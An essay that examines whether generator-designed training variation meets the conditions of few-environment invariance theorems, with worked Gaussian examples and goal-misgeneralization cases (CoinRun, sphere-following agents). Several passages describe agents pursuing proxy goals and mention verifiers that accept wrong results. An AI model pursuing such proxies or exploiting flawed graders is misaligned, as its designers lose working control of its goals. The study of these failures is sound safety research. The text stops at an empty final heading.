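# Does designer-built variation in agent training meet the assumptions of few-environment invariance guarantees?

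## Training environments, proxy goals and the promise of invariance

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores the results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents this way on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. A program generated the levels, which differed widely in setting and difficulty, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally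 ignored the coin.

The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to pursue, in this case the coin. Going right is a proxy goal, which is a different goal that earns about the same reward in training but calls for different behaviour elsewhere. In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal there. To "pursue" a goal here means only to behave in a way that serves it. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) does not require the agent to represent the goal internally or to desire it.

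CoinRun's levels were varied, but Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agents had needed a different kind of diversity. Research on prediction suggests what kind that might be. Some theorems guarantee that a learner can discard misleading features after seeing only a few training environments, provided those features shift between environments in an independent and non-degenerate way. When developers train agents, they choose the shifts themselves. Does the variation they choose meet the theorems' conditions, and what follows if a proxy goal varies together with the intended goal in every environment? The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists diversifying the training environment among the potentially promising ways to address the root causes of misalignment (AI systems working towards ends that their makers did not intend), so the kind of diversity developers supply may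 matter a good deal.

### Features that hold and features that shift

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with photographs of cows, mostly in green pasture, and camels, mostly in desert. A neural network can score well on these pictures by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand in pasture in one and 90% in the other. Green predicts "cow" well in both countries, but not equally well, whereas the animal's shape has the same relationship to the label in both. An invariance method keeps relationships that stay the same across environments, so it relies on shape and discounts the color of the landscape.

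Each country's pictures form an environment, which in this theory means one labelled distribution of training data. An invariant feature is one whose relation to the correct answer is the same in every possible environment. A spurious feature predicts the correct answer in training, but that relation can change between environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) avoids the word "spurious" because the correct answer may itself cause such a feature, in which case the correlation is real but unreliable.

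Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the test with a numerical example. A quantity Y equals X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. In one environment X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10, and in the other both have variance 20. The best linear rule using both inputs gives X₁ a weight of 1/11 and X₂ a weight of 10/11 in the first environment, and 1/21 and 20/21 in the second. The best rule using X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both. X₂ predicts Y better than X₁ does in each environment, so a learner that pools the data gives X₂ most of the weight. If someone then sets X₂ by hand to a large value, such as a million, the pooled rule's error grows without limit as that value increases, while the rule based on X₁ predicts as well as before.

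Invariant risk minimization turns this into a training objective. The learner is trained to find a representation of the input that keeps total error low and for which the same final classifier is best in every training environment. This requires a record of which environment each example came from. Researchers usually shuffle their examples together, which, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, destroys the evidence of how the data change from source to source.

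Two environments are enough to expose a single shifting feature, but real inputs contain many, and a learner can combine them. Some weighted combination of background colour, lighting and camera angle might happen to have the same relation to "cow" in both countries, even though each of the three shifts. Each additional environment can rule out some of these coincidental combinations. Theorists usually assume the learner has unlimited examples from each environment, so any remaining failure must come from having too few environments. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, define environment complexity as the number of environments a method needs before it relies only on invariant features.

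The measure also has a practical motive. Chen and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that is trained on records from a few hospitals but has to serve many others. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved for a simple linear model that invariant risk minimization needs more environments than there are spurious dimensions, which is more than any group of hospitals is likely to supply. For a related model, Chen and colleagues proposed another algorithm that needs a number of environments that grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious dimensions. Both results assume non-degenerate variation, meaning that the relation between any combination of spurious features and the correct answer changes across environments.

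### How designers vary training

Simulated tasks are easier to obtain in large numbers than hospitals. A developer writes a generator, which is a program or procedure that produces task instances. A task instance is a single level, episode or problem, and a randomised parameter is a quantity in the generator that the developer deliberately varies. Engineers often use "environment" for a whole game, a simulator or a mock application, so a thousand environments in a paper may not be a thousand in the theorists' sense.

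Domain randomization, the oldest of the common methods, comes from robotics. Developers choose a fixed distribution of generator settings and train on task instances sampled from it. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure, in which developers list the simulator parameters to vary, such as friction or motor torque, give each a range, and draw new values uniformly at the start of every episode. The paper's lunar-lander task varied only the strength of the main engine, drawn from between 8 and 20 against a default of 13. A task with a simulated robot arm varied eight parameters, the gain and maximum torque of each joint. Developers hope that the real robot will then look like one more variation. They may randomize any part of the task except the reward function and the discount factor (the rate at which later rewards lose value), so the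 intended goal stays the same while its surroundings change. If the policy fails on the real machine, they adjust the ranges by trial and error, often without knowing how the ranges affect the learned behaviour.

Procedural generation goes further and builds whole levels. CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a suite of such games designed to encourage robust generalization. Another Procgen game builds a maze with a standard algorithm and puts cheese at a random spot in it. Langosco and colleagues changed the generator so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner. The mazes varied as much as before, but "go to the corner" had become a proxy goal.

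Developers of agents built on large language models now generate tasks together with the software in which the agent carries them out. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes a widespread approach in which developers wrap existing static tasks in programmatic rules, so that an agent can act and get a result back. The survey gives the example of Scale-SWE, which creates programming tasks by having one agent build the setting, another write the tests and a third write the problem statement. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents a pipeline with 1,000 synthetic environments in the engineers' sense, 35,062 tools, and 10,000 tasks with code to check them. Such training can carry over to tasks from elsewhere. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on the model of that name, reports that reinforcement learning on synthetic agent tasks alone brought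 substantial gains on three outside tool-use benchmarks.

*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) describes its task generator in enough detail to show what varies and what stays fixed. A language model, the "builder", writes mock applications for purposes such as shopping, messaging and finance, each with a database and a set of tools. It then writes an instruction, a starting database, and a verifier, a short program that returns success or failure. Szot and colleagues control the number of applications, the number of tasks in each, the number of starting databases per task, and the amount of distracting data. With 64 applications and 10,472 tools, they produced 458,752 tasks. But one builder model wrote all the components, each task needs the tools of a single application, and the agent must finish every episode with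 the same completion call.

They found that as the budget grows, new tools and new databases improve performance on outside benchmarks more than new tasks for existing tools do. This is good evidence that the kind of diversity matters for capability. But Langosco and colleagues list training diverse enough to produce robust capabilities as a prerequisite for goal misgeneralization, along with a proxy that matches the intended goal in training and diverges from it later. Diversity that builds skill without distinguishing the proxy from the intended goal leaves both prerequisites in place.

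### From features to goals

Langosco and colleagues observed that their agents' failure resembles the failure of a classifier that uses unreliable features, and suggested that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments might help. They did not test the suggestion. To bring the theorems to bear on goals at all, one has to translate the terms of prediction into those of agent training:

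| In prediction | In agent training | In CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, or label | What the designers reward | Touching the coin |
| Feature | An aspect of the situation that an agent could pursue | The coin; the right-hand end |
| Invariant feature | The aspect that the intended goal concerns | The coin |
| Spurious feature | An aspect that a proxy goal concerns | The right-hand end |
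| Environment | A labelled family of tasks | All levels from one version of the generator |

On this reading, every CoinRun training level came from one environment, however many levels there were. A developer could sort the levels into several environments, say by difficulty, but going to the right-hand end would lead to the coin just as reliably in each one. An invariance method would therefore have no basis for rejecting that goal.

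The training included no distinguishing instance, a task instance in which pursuing the proxy goal earns clearly less than pursuing the intended goal. The term adapts a definition from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. A level is distinguishing by a margin C if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return under the true goal. Two families of CoinRun levels with different shares of misplaced coins would correspond to the two countries with different shares of cows in pasture.

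The translation from classifiers to agents is an analogy, so it does not turn theorems about classifiers into theorems about agents. The analogy is weakest on where the data come from, because an agent's actions help determine what it meets next, whereas a classifier's output does not change the photograph it is given. Shah and colleagues demonstrate this with a small simulated world in which an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, and the trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent is still unskilled, the plot is usually full and faster chopping always earns more reward. Once the agent is competent, it usually chops down every tree and then earns almost no reward for a long period before it learns to leave some standing. The designers changed no parameters during training, but the agent's growing skill moved it out of the conditions in which "chop as fast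 as possible" and "chop sustainably" led to the same behavior.

Unlike a label, which gives the right answer for every example, a reward only scores what the agent did. An agent that always runs right learns nothing about a coin that the generator has placed but the agent never touches. Shah and colleagues draw the parallel with prediction differently. They treat situations as inputs and actions as outputs, so a goal describes the learned behaviour rather than being a feature of the input.

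Domain randomization draws new settings for each episode and trains one policy on the mixture, so its data are more like the single pile of photographs than the two separate piles. Developers know the settings and could sort episodes by them, but the standard method does not.

### Correct and incorrect rewards

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since agents received it only for getting the coin, but they still learned to go right. Shah and colleagues report a similar case in a three-dimensional world, where an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and a partner that knew the order went ahead of it. The agent never received a reward in training for following as such. When the experimenters substituted a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and incurred repeated penalties, although it could observe its own past reward.

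Reward misspecification is a different fault, in which the training signal rewards something the designers do not want. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent exploiting a misspecified reward does the wrong thing and scores highly, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly on its training reward once the situation changes. Shah and colleagues add that a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is still capable of the intended task in the new situation, since otherwise it may fail for lack of skill. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the agent then generalizes badly from it.

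When designers build the variation themselves, both faults concern the instances that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. Such an instance counts against the proxy only if its reward is correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but concede that in practice reward functions may be wrong in exactly these cases. The assumption is easy to meet in a coin game, because touching a coin is easy to detect wherever the coin lies. It is a stronger assumption for a language-model agent whose grader is a program written by another model. Szot and colleagues reject a task unless its verifier returns failure on the starting database and success after a reference solution has run. That filter checks only two states of the database, and an agent can reach many others. They trained their models to imitate a stronger model, using the first of its attempts that the verifier accepted. If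 the verifier accepts a wrong result, that result can become a training example, and a task that would have distinguished the two goals can teach the proxy instead.

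## What the theorems require of the variation

In 2020, Rosenfeld and colleagues introduced the data model used to prove that invariant risk minimization needs more environments than there are spurious dimensions. Later work lowered the required number of environments by keeping most of that model and changing what varies in it. Because the model is simple enough for exact proofs, we can see which property of the environments each proof depends on.

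### The Gaussian model

The model first draws the correct answer, y, which is +1 (say, "cow") with a fixed probability and −1 ("camel") otherwise. It then draws two groups of hidden features from normal distributions. The invariant features have mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c², and the spurious features have mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e². Each mean is a list of numbers, one per feature. The subscript e stands for the environment, and only μ_e and σ_e² can differ between environments.

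The learner receives only an observation that mixes the two groups of hidden features, much as a photograph mixes an animal's shape with its background. Rosenfeld and colleagues require only that different sets of hidden features produce different observations, so that a learner could in principle undo the mixing. As usual in this theory, the learner also has unlimited examples, each labeled with its environment.

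In this model, an ideal linear classifier gives a feature with mean y·m and variance v a weight of 2m/v. This weight is the same in every environment for the invariant features but changes between environments for the spurious ones.

A combination of spurious features can keep a fixed ratio of mean to variance even when the ratio for each feature changes. For example, let background and lighting be spurious features, each with variance 1. Their means are 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. The best weight for background falls from 4 to 2 and the best weight for lighting rises from 2 to 4, so the learner can reject each of them. But their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both environments, so its best weight is 3 in both, and the learner can't distinguish it from a dependable feature such as the animal's shape. A third environment with means of 1 and 1 would change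 the sum's best weight and leave no other combination of the two fixed. A third environment with means of 1.5 and 1.5 would not help, because the sum would still have mean 3.

### Counting environments against spurious dimensions

Let E be the number of training environments and d_s the number of spurious dimensions. Theorem 5.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues has two parts, both for linear mixing, in which each observed quantity is a weighted sum of the hidden features.

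Invariant risk minimization requires a representation for which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. If the number of training environments, E, is greater than the number of spurious dimensions, d_s, and the environments are non-degenerate, any linear representation that meets this requirement gives no weight to spurious features, provided the classifier doesn't ignore its input. The classifier is then optimal for that representation in every possible environment.

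If E is equal to d_s or smaller, and the spurious means are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some representation satisfies the constraint but still uses spurious features. It also makes fewer errors in training than the optimal invariant predictor, the best classifier that uses only invariant features.

The proof of the second direction generalizes the example of background and lighting. The learner needs a weighted combination of spurious features whose mean, divided by its variance, is the same in every environment. Each environment adds one linear equation in the d_s weights, so a solution always exists if there are at most d_s environments and the means are independent. A classifier that adds this combination to the invariant features has more information about y, so its training error is lower than that of a classifier using the invariant features alone. Invariant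 risk minimization selects the classifier with the lowest error among those that meet its constraint, so it would choose one that uses spurious features even if the optimization were perfect.

The wrong solution can have a large advantage. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a classifier can meet the constraint using only spurious features and still beat the optimal invariant predictor in every training environment where the surviving combination predicts y strongly enough. In their simulations, this remained likely until the number of environments reached roughly d_s minus the number of invariant dimensions. When spurious dimensions far outnumber invariant ones, as they expect in images, that threshold is close to d_s.

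They also ran a small test with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the spurious ones allowed 99.8% on data like the training data. With fewer than six environments, invariant risk minimization did about as well as ordinary training, and both failed badly when the spurious correlations were reversed. With more than six, and occasionally with exactly six, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. They had to tune the penalty and the learning rate carefully because the method otherwise tended to converge to the same solution as ordinary training.

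### What non-degeneracy excludes

The favourable direction of Theorem 5.1 requires two conditions. The first is that no environment's spurious mean is an affine combination of the others (a weighted sum whose weights add up to one). The useless third environment above fails this condition because its mean, (1.5, 1.5), is halfway between (2, 1) and (1, 2).

The second condition concerns the variances. For an environment whose mean is a weighted sum of other means, the same weighted sum of the other variances is subtracted from its variance, and the difference is divided by one minus the sum of the weights. The result must differ between at least two environments. In effect, this excludes any combination of spurious features whose mean changes linearly with the variance across environments. If such a combination exists, a learner may be able to add just enough of an invariant feature to keep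 the best weight constant.

Algebra that is not in the paper shows that the theorem's threshold is one environment too low. A straight-line relation of this kind has d_s + 2 adjustable numbers (a weight for each spurious feature, a slope and an intercept), and each environment fixes one of them. If the variances differ, such a relation therefore always exists with d_s + 1 environments, and the second condition cannot hold. For example, suppose an invariant feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and a spurious feature has mean 2 and variance 1 in the first environment and mean 3 and variance 2 in the second. Adding 1.618 times the invariant feature to the spurious one gives a sum whose mean and variance are both 3.618 in the first environment and both 4.618 in the second. The sum's best weight is therefore 2 in both environments, and it predicts better than the invariant feature does. One more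 environment removes such cases, except by coincidence. The first condition then has to apply to each group of d_s + 1 means separately, because no larger set of points in d_s dimensions can be affinely independent. The error in the threshold may matter little in practice, given that invariant risk minimization succeeded in the test above with seven environments and six spurious dimensions.

Rosenfeld and colleagues call the conditions mild because the exceptions have measure zero under any absolutely continuous density over the environments' parameters. If the means and variances come from a distribution that spreads its probability smoothly over all the dimensions, the chance of drawing an exception is zero, just as three points drawn at random in a plane have no chance of falling exactly on one line. This is correct except in the marginal case of d_s + 1 environments.

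But the remark concerns parameters drawn from such a distribution. If someone sets the lighting by a fixed rule from the background, or never changes it, every mean lies on the same line. The exception then has probability one, however many environments there are. This possibility matters wherever people or programs design the variation. Even when the exception has probability zero, three points can lie almost on a line, and a learner with limited data may miss the difference that unlimited data would reveal.

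### What buys a smaller count

A learner can avoid some of these conditions by using other information in the data. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) keeps the Gaussian model with linear mixing and proposes two methods. Both find the directions in which the data shift between environments, remove them, and train an ordinary classifier on what remains.

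ISR-Mean, the first method, compares the average "cow" observation across environments. Each average is the sum of an invariant part and a spurious part that depends on μ_e. Subtracting one environment's average from another's cancels the invariant part and leaves only spurious directions. The method needs d_s + 1 environments because d_s + 1 averages can yield d_s independent differences. The means must also be affinely independent, since otherwise some differences are linear combinations of others and the method misses a spurious direction. It needs no condition on the variances.

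That count is partly due to the model's symmetry. The "camel" mean is the "cow" mean with its sign reversed, so it adds nothing new. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to problems with k possible answers and arbitrary means, and reduced the count to about d_s/k + 1, which is roughly half the original number for two answers. The reduction requires that the means of different answers in different environments do not duplicate one another.

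ISR-Cov, the second method, needs only two environments, however many spurious dimensions there are. It compares how the "cow" examples vary around their average in each environment. The invariant part of that variation is again the same in both environments and cancels, which leaves the spurious part multiplied by the difference between the two variances. The method therefore works if those variances differ, even if the means are the same.

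The small number of environments needed depends on the model being isotropic, meaning that a single number, σ_e², scales the variance of every spurious feature. Changing σ_e² changes the variance along all d_s spurious directions, so one subtraction reveals them all. If only the lighting became more variable between two environments, the same subtraction would reveal the lighting but miss the background.

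Even when the model's assumptions hold, two environments are enough only if their variances are far enough apart for the available data. Wang and colleagues warn that sampling noise can hide the difference when the variances are close, and their experiments used a more robust version of the method that pools several pairs of environments. One of their standard benchmarks gave every environment the same spurious variance, so it could not test ISR-Cov properly. They built a variant in which the spurious features' σ_e ranged from 0.1 to 0.3. On this variant, with 10,000 examples per environment, the method matched the optimal invariant predictor when given two or more environments.

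Chen and colleagues dropped the isotropic assumption. They give each environment its own covariance matrix for the spurious features, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly it varies with the others. One part of the matrix can be anything up to a certain size, even if an adversary chooses it. The other part is a d_s-by-d_s table of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, multiplied by its own transpose, with a new table drawn for each environment. Under this assumption, their method, iterative feature matching, needs a logarithmic number of environments, ignoring further logarithmic factors in the number used at each round. The guarantee holds with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast as d_s grows.

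The method divides the environments into groups. With the first group, it keeps as many combinations of features as it can whose covariances agree across the group, then repeats the search among those combinations with the next group. Because the tables are random, the chance that the covariances of any fixed set of spurious combinations nearly agree falls exponentially as the group grows. Infinitely many sets are possible, but Chen and colleagues approximate them with a finite collection and show that a modest group rules out every set containing more than about half of the remaining spurious dimensions. Each round therefore removes at least about half of them, so 32 spurious dimensions disappear in a handful of rounds.

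The halving can be repeated because the environments are independent. The combinations that survive the first round are those that happened to agree in the first group of environments. Because the second group's covariances are unrelated to the first's, the survivors are no more likely to agree there than any other combinations, and the same calculation applies again. If the second group repeated the first group's covariances, every survivor would pass again and the extra environments would contribute nothing. Chen and colleagues describe the danger as environments "colluding" to create a misleading solution, which can happen when a learner fits all the environments together and looks for one combination that suits the whole set.

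In an appendix, Chen and colleagues give a method that needs only two environments under the same assumption. It subtracts one covariance matrix from the other, and it succeeds because random noise in every entry makes the difference cover every spurious direction. They call this method extremely brittle and reliant on the data model. ISR-Cov uses a similar subtraction, so its ability to work with two environments probably also depends more on the model than on anything one could expect of real data.

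Richer variation does not help a learner that makes no use of it. With the same random covariances and no more than d_s environments, Chen and colleagues prove that invariant risk minimization can still rely only on spurious features if the spurious means are linearly independent. Each environment's constraint is an ellipsoid through the origin, and such surfaces generally meet in an even number of points, so they must also meet somewhere besides the origin. That second point is a combination of spurious features that satisfies every environment's constraint. Ordinary training on the pooled data does no better. In a version of the model where the non-random parts of the covariances are isotropic, any linear classifier that exceeds a certain accuracy in every training environment performs no better than chance once the spurious means change sign. When spurious dimensions greatly outnumber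 invariant ones, that accuracy threshold can be barely above 50%.

Experiments support matching features across environments more than they support the exact algorithm. On synthetic data with 3 invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy for the same number of environments. On images of handwritten digits with an added row of digit-correlated noise, Chen and colleagues expected the algorithm's unsupervised matching stage to fail to extract useful features, so they tested a related method that matches features while training the classifier. With a three-layer network and 12 environments, this method reached 77.9% accuracy when it matched features at every layer, compared with 56.1% for invariant risk minimization and 56.0% for ordinary training.

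### When the mixing is not linear

All these counts assume linear mixing. Theorem 6.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues allows any mixing and a learner that can undo it, and in that setting adding environments offers much less protection than in the linear case.

The proof constructs a predictor that only appears to be invariant. It places balls around each training environment's spurious mean and around that mean's mirror image for the opposite answer, making them large enough to hold nearly all of that environment's examples. The predictor uses only invariant features inside the balls, but outside them it uses all features, exactly as an ordinarily trained classifier would. With 1,000 spurious dimensions, unit variance and balls of radius 39, at most about 3 in 100 trillion training examples fall outside. The penalty that invariant risk minimization applies to this predictor is therefore tiny,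 and Rosenfeld and colleagues note that distinguishing it from the truly invariant predictor would take exponentially many samples.

In a new environment whose mean is a moderate distance from all the training means, nearly every example falls outside the balls, so the predictor relies on spurious features again. If the training environments were also fairly similar to one another, and the new one reverses their correlations strongly enough, the predictor's error rate is more than 97.5% minus a small correction that shrinks as that distance grows.

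In the linear case, an environment that rules out a spurious combination rules it out everywhere, but in the nonlinear case it constrains the learner only near its own examples. A guarantee would need training environments that at least roughly cover the whole space of possible spurious shifts, and Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary training could be expected to do just as well with such coverage. They extend the result to several related objectives, including one that penalizes differences in error between environments. The theorem proves that a predictor can score well on the objective while still relying on spurious features, but not that training a neural network will produce one.

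One way around the difficulty is to have a neural network extract features and then apply a linear method to them. Wang and colleagues did this with Waterbirds, a set of images in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. They measured each model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. For ordinarily trained networks, ISR-Mean raised this accuracy from 62.9% to 76.1%, and ISR-Cov raised it to 82.5%. With environment labels on only a tenth of the training images, ISR-Mean still reached 73.4%. The improvement was less than one percentage point for networks already trained to do well on their worst combination.

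These results are encouraging for linear methods on learned features. But in Waterbirds, the experimenters had already identified the background as the spurious feature and sorted the images by it into two environments, water and land.

### The requirements

The proofs do not all need the same things. Between them they give seven requirements against which to judge a set of training environments:

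1. The invariant features must be stable. Their joint distribution with the correct answer has to be the same in every environment, including those the learner has yet to meet. ISR-Mean and iterative feature matching are strict about this, because they may discard a useful feature if its average or its spread shifts between environments.

2. Every spurious direction must move, combinations of features included. ISR-Cov can meet this requirement by changing one number only because that number scales every spurious feature.

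3. The shifts must be independent across environments. Theorem 5.1 and ISR-Mean need only the geometric kind of independence, in which no mean is an affine combination of the others. The logarithmic count needs the statistical kind, with fresh randomness in every environment.

4. The learner must know which environment each example came from. Labels on a fraction of the examples may be enough in practice, but they have to separate groups in which the spurious relations really differ.

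5. The mixing must be linear, or a earlier stage of processing must make it approximately so. Otherwise the environments have to cover the space of shifts.

6. Each environment must supply ample data, and more of it as the environments become more alike.

7. The learner must use the environment labels, which ordinary training on pooled examples does not do.

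## A designed generator tested against the requirements

A generator meets several of these requirements more easily than a group of hospitals could. Developers can label each task instance with its environment by logging the settings that produced it, and they can produce as many instances as their budget allows. They also decide what earns reward and can hold that constant while other things change. It is less certain that every spurious direction varies and that the shifts are independent, because both depend on which quantities the developers chose to randomise.

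The derivation and worked numbers below use the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues but do not appear in their paper. They apply the conditions from the papers on environment complexity to task generators, which those papers do not do.

### Directions that a generator can move

Suppose a generator has k randomised parameters, and let θ_e be the list of their values in environment e. In the simplest case, each parameter shifts the means of the spurious features in proportion to its value:

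μ_e = μ_0 + Kθ_e

The vector μ_0 contains the spurious features' means when every parameter is zero. K is a matrix with one row per spurious feature and one column per parameter, and each entry is how much a feature's mean changes when a parameter rises by one unit. Statisticians use similar models for data from changing conditions. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (Bühlmann and Ćevid, 2020) reviews methods for data perturbed by observed external variables, which here are a generator's settings.

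Subtracting one environment's means from another's removes μ_0 and leaves K multiplied by the difference in settings. Every difference in means is therefore a weighted sum of the k columns of K, so the differences span at most k dimensions, however many environments the developers draw. With two parameters, for example, the means of a thousand environments all lie on one plane.

Designed variation can satisfy the theorems with no more environments than natural variation would need. Suppose there are as many parameters as spurious features, and K is invertible, so the parameters can move the features in every direction. Suppose also that the developers draw each parameter independently from a continuous range. With k + 1 environments, the chance that any mean is an affine combination of the others is then zero. ISR-Mean needs no other kind of variation, and invariant risk minimization needs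 one more environment if the variances also change.

Problems arise when the parameters cannot shift the means of the spurious features in every direction. With 20 spurious features and 5 parameters, at least 15 independent combinations of features have the same mean in every environment. Any such combination with a nonzero mean helps predict the correct answer, and drawing more environments will not reveal that it is spurious. The number of parameters is only an upper limit on the number of directions they shift. For example, a thousand parameters that control only wall textures would not change a coin's position.

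Developers may prefer to define an environment by a range of settings, such as all levels with low friction, rather than a single setting. The environment's mean is then μ_0 plus K times the average setting, and the spread of the settings adds K·Cov(θ)·Kᵀ to the covariance of the features. Both changes stay within the span of K's columns, so wider ranges move the features further in those directions without adding new ones.

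The limit of k dimensions depends on the straight-line response. If one parameter t moves two features to t and t², the values 0, 1 and 2 give means of (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). These do not lie on a line, so a single parameter exposes both features. The benefit is smaller over narrow ranges: between t = 1 and t = 1.1, the curve departs from a straight line by at most 0.0025. Curvature also cannot expose a feature that the generator never changes.

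The nearest published result is for linear regression. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, proved that training data determine the true relation between inputs and answer only along directions in which the inputs' means or variances shifted. If later shifts stay within those directions, the data still determine the most robust predictor, even though part of the true relation is unknown. *Anchor regression* (2018) minimises the worst error over shifts up to a given strength, and Kostin and colleagues show that these shifts stay within the directions seen in training. The guarantee in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) also requires new shifts to occur in the same direction as those in training. This result is probably the best defence of randomising only a few parameters,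 since a proxy that the generator never varies does no harm if nothing varies it after training either.

Kostin and colleagues show that when shifts occur in directions not seen in training, the lowest achievable worst-case error grows with the permitted size of the new shift. If that size is large enough, the best predictor gives no weight to the new directions. But to use this result, someone must specify in advance which directions might shift. The training data cannot identify them, because invariant features may also have stayed constant in training. A user who distrusts every feature that stayed constant will discard any such invariant features along with the proxies.

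Kostin and colleagues also tested existing methods on gene activity measured in single cells, where experimenters had chosen which genes to disable. Each of the 28 tasks was to predict one gene's activity from that of three others. The training data combined undisturbed cells with cells in which one of the three genes was disabled. The test data included a growing share of cells in which a different one of the three was disabled. As that share grew, the existing robust methods fell further short of the best achievable performance, while a method that allowed for unseen directions generalised better. The setting resembles a generator with one randomised parameter, although the task was prediction and involved no agent.

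### A proxy that never varies

A small example shows what a learner does with a direction that does not vary. The correct answer is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the learner has three features. The table lists each feature's mean when the answer is +1 (the mean's sign reverses for −1), its variance, and the best weight, which is twice the mean divided by the variance.

| Feature | Mean | Variance | Best weight |
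|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1 in every environment | 1 | 2 |
| Randomised spurious | 0.5, 1 or 2, depending on the environment | 1 | 1, 2 or 4 |
| Fixed proxy | 1 in every environment | 0.25 | 8 |

The randomised feature's best weight changes between environments, so an invariance method can use that change to reject it. The fixed proxy's best weight is 8 in all three environments and would be 8 in any other environment from the same generator. The proxy is spurious because its relation to the answer could change outside training, but the training data would be the same if that relation could never change.

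A classifier that uses the invariant feature and the proxy therefore weights them 2 and 8 everywhere. When the answer is +1, its score has a mean of 2 + 8 = 10 and a variance of 2² × 1 + 8² × 0.25 = 20, or a standard deviation of about 4.47. The mean is 2.24 standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is right 98.7% of the time. If the proxy reverses after training, the mean becomes 2 − 8 = −6, which is 1.34 standard deviations below zero, and accuracy falls to 9.0%. The invariant feature alone would give 84.1% accuracy in both cases.

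Invariant risk minimization would choose the classifier that uses the proxy because that classifier is more accurate, and ordinary training would use the proxy too. The method does remove the randomised feature, which helps if that feature later shifts, but it does not prevent reliance on the proxy.

Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that all spurious features share one variance. The proxy in the example has a different variance, but rescaling it removes the difference. Doubling the proxy gives it a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, matching that of the randomised feature, and halves its weight to 4 without changing any prediction. The spurious means are then (0.5, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 2), which lie on one line. The theorem's condition on the means excludes this kind of arrangement.

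Randomising the wrong thing can even favour the proxy. Suppose a display setting changes the strength of the intended feature, so that the feature's mean is 1 in some environments and 1.5 in others. Its best weight then changes from 2 to 3. The feature is no longer invariant in the model's strict sense, though the developers still want the agent to rely on it. A linear representation that satisfies invariant risk minimization must drop it and can keep only the proxy. A classifier using only the proxy would be right 97.7% of the time in training and 2.3% of the time after a reversal. A nonlinear representation might correct for the display setting and keep the intended feature, but the linear guarantee doesn't ensure this.

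### Two proxies that vary together

Varying every proxy is not enough either. Suppose the fixed proxy is replaced with two proxies whose means are a and a + 1, where a is a randomised parameter, and whose variances are both 0.25. Their best weights are 4 and 12 when a is 0.5, and 16 and 24 when a is 2. Each proxy's relation to the answer changes between environments, so a developer who checked them one at a time would conclude that training had varied both.

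The difference between the proxies (second minus first) has mean 1 and variance 0.5 at every value of a, and its best weight is always 4. In the derivation's terms, K has a single column, which moves both features equally and so leaves their difference unchanged. The earlier example of background and lighting also had a combination that stayed fixed, but a third environment could make that combination vary. Here the difference keeps a mean of 1 however many values of a are added.

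A classifier that uses the invariant feature and this difference is 95.8% accurate in training, because its score has mean 2 + 4 = 6 and variance 4 + 4² × 0.5 = 12. If the difference reverses, the mean becomes −2 and accuracy drops to 28%.

The difference can reverse even when each proxy's mean stays within its training range. If a ranged from 0 to 2 in training, the first proxy's mean ranged from 0 to 2 and the second's from 1 to 3. A new environment with means of 2 and 1 would reverse the difference. A difficulty setting that both lengthens levels and adds enemies could create such a pair of proxies. The agent would train on short and long levels, and with few and many enemies, but never on a long level with few enemies.

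Developers can fix this by drawing two parameters independently. Three environments then satisfy the condition on the means almost surely. Even a tiny amount of independent variation is enough in theory, because the theorem assumes unlimited data. But if the difference has a mean of 1 in one environment and 1.01 in another, a learner needs about 40,000 examples from each before the gap is twice its standard error. The classifier's best weight on the difference changes only from 4 to 4.04, so penalizing weights that change between environments would have very little effect.

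### What a change in variance reveals

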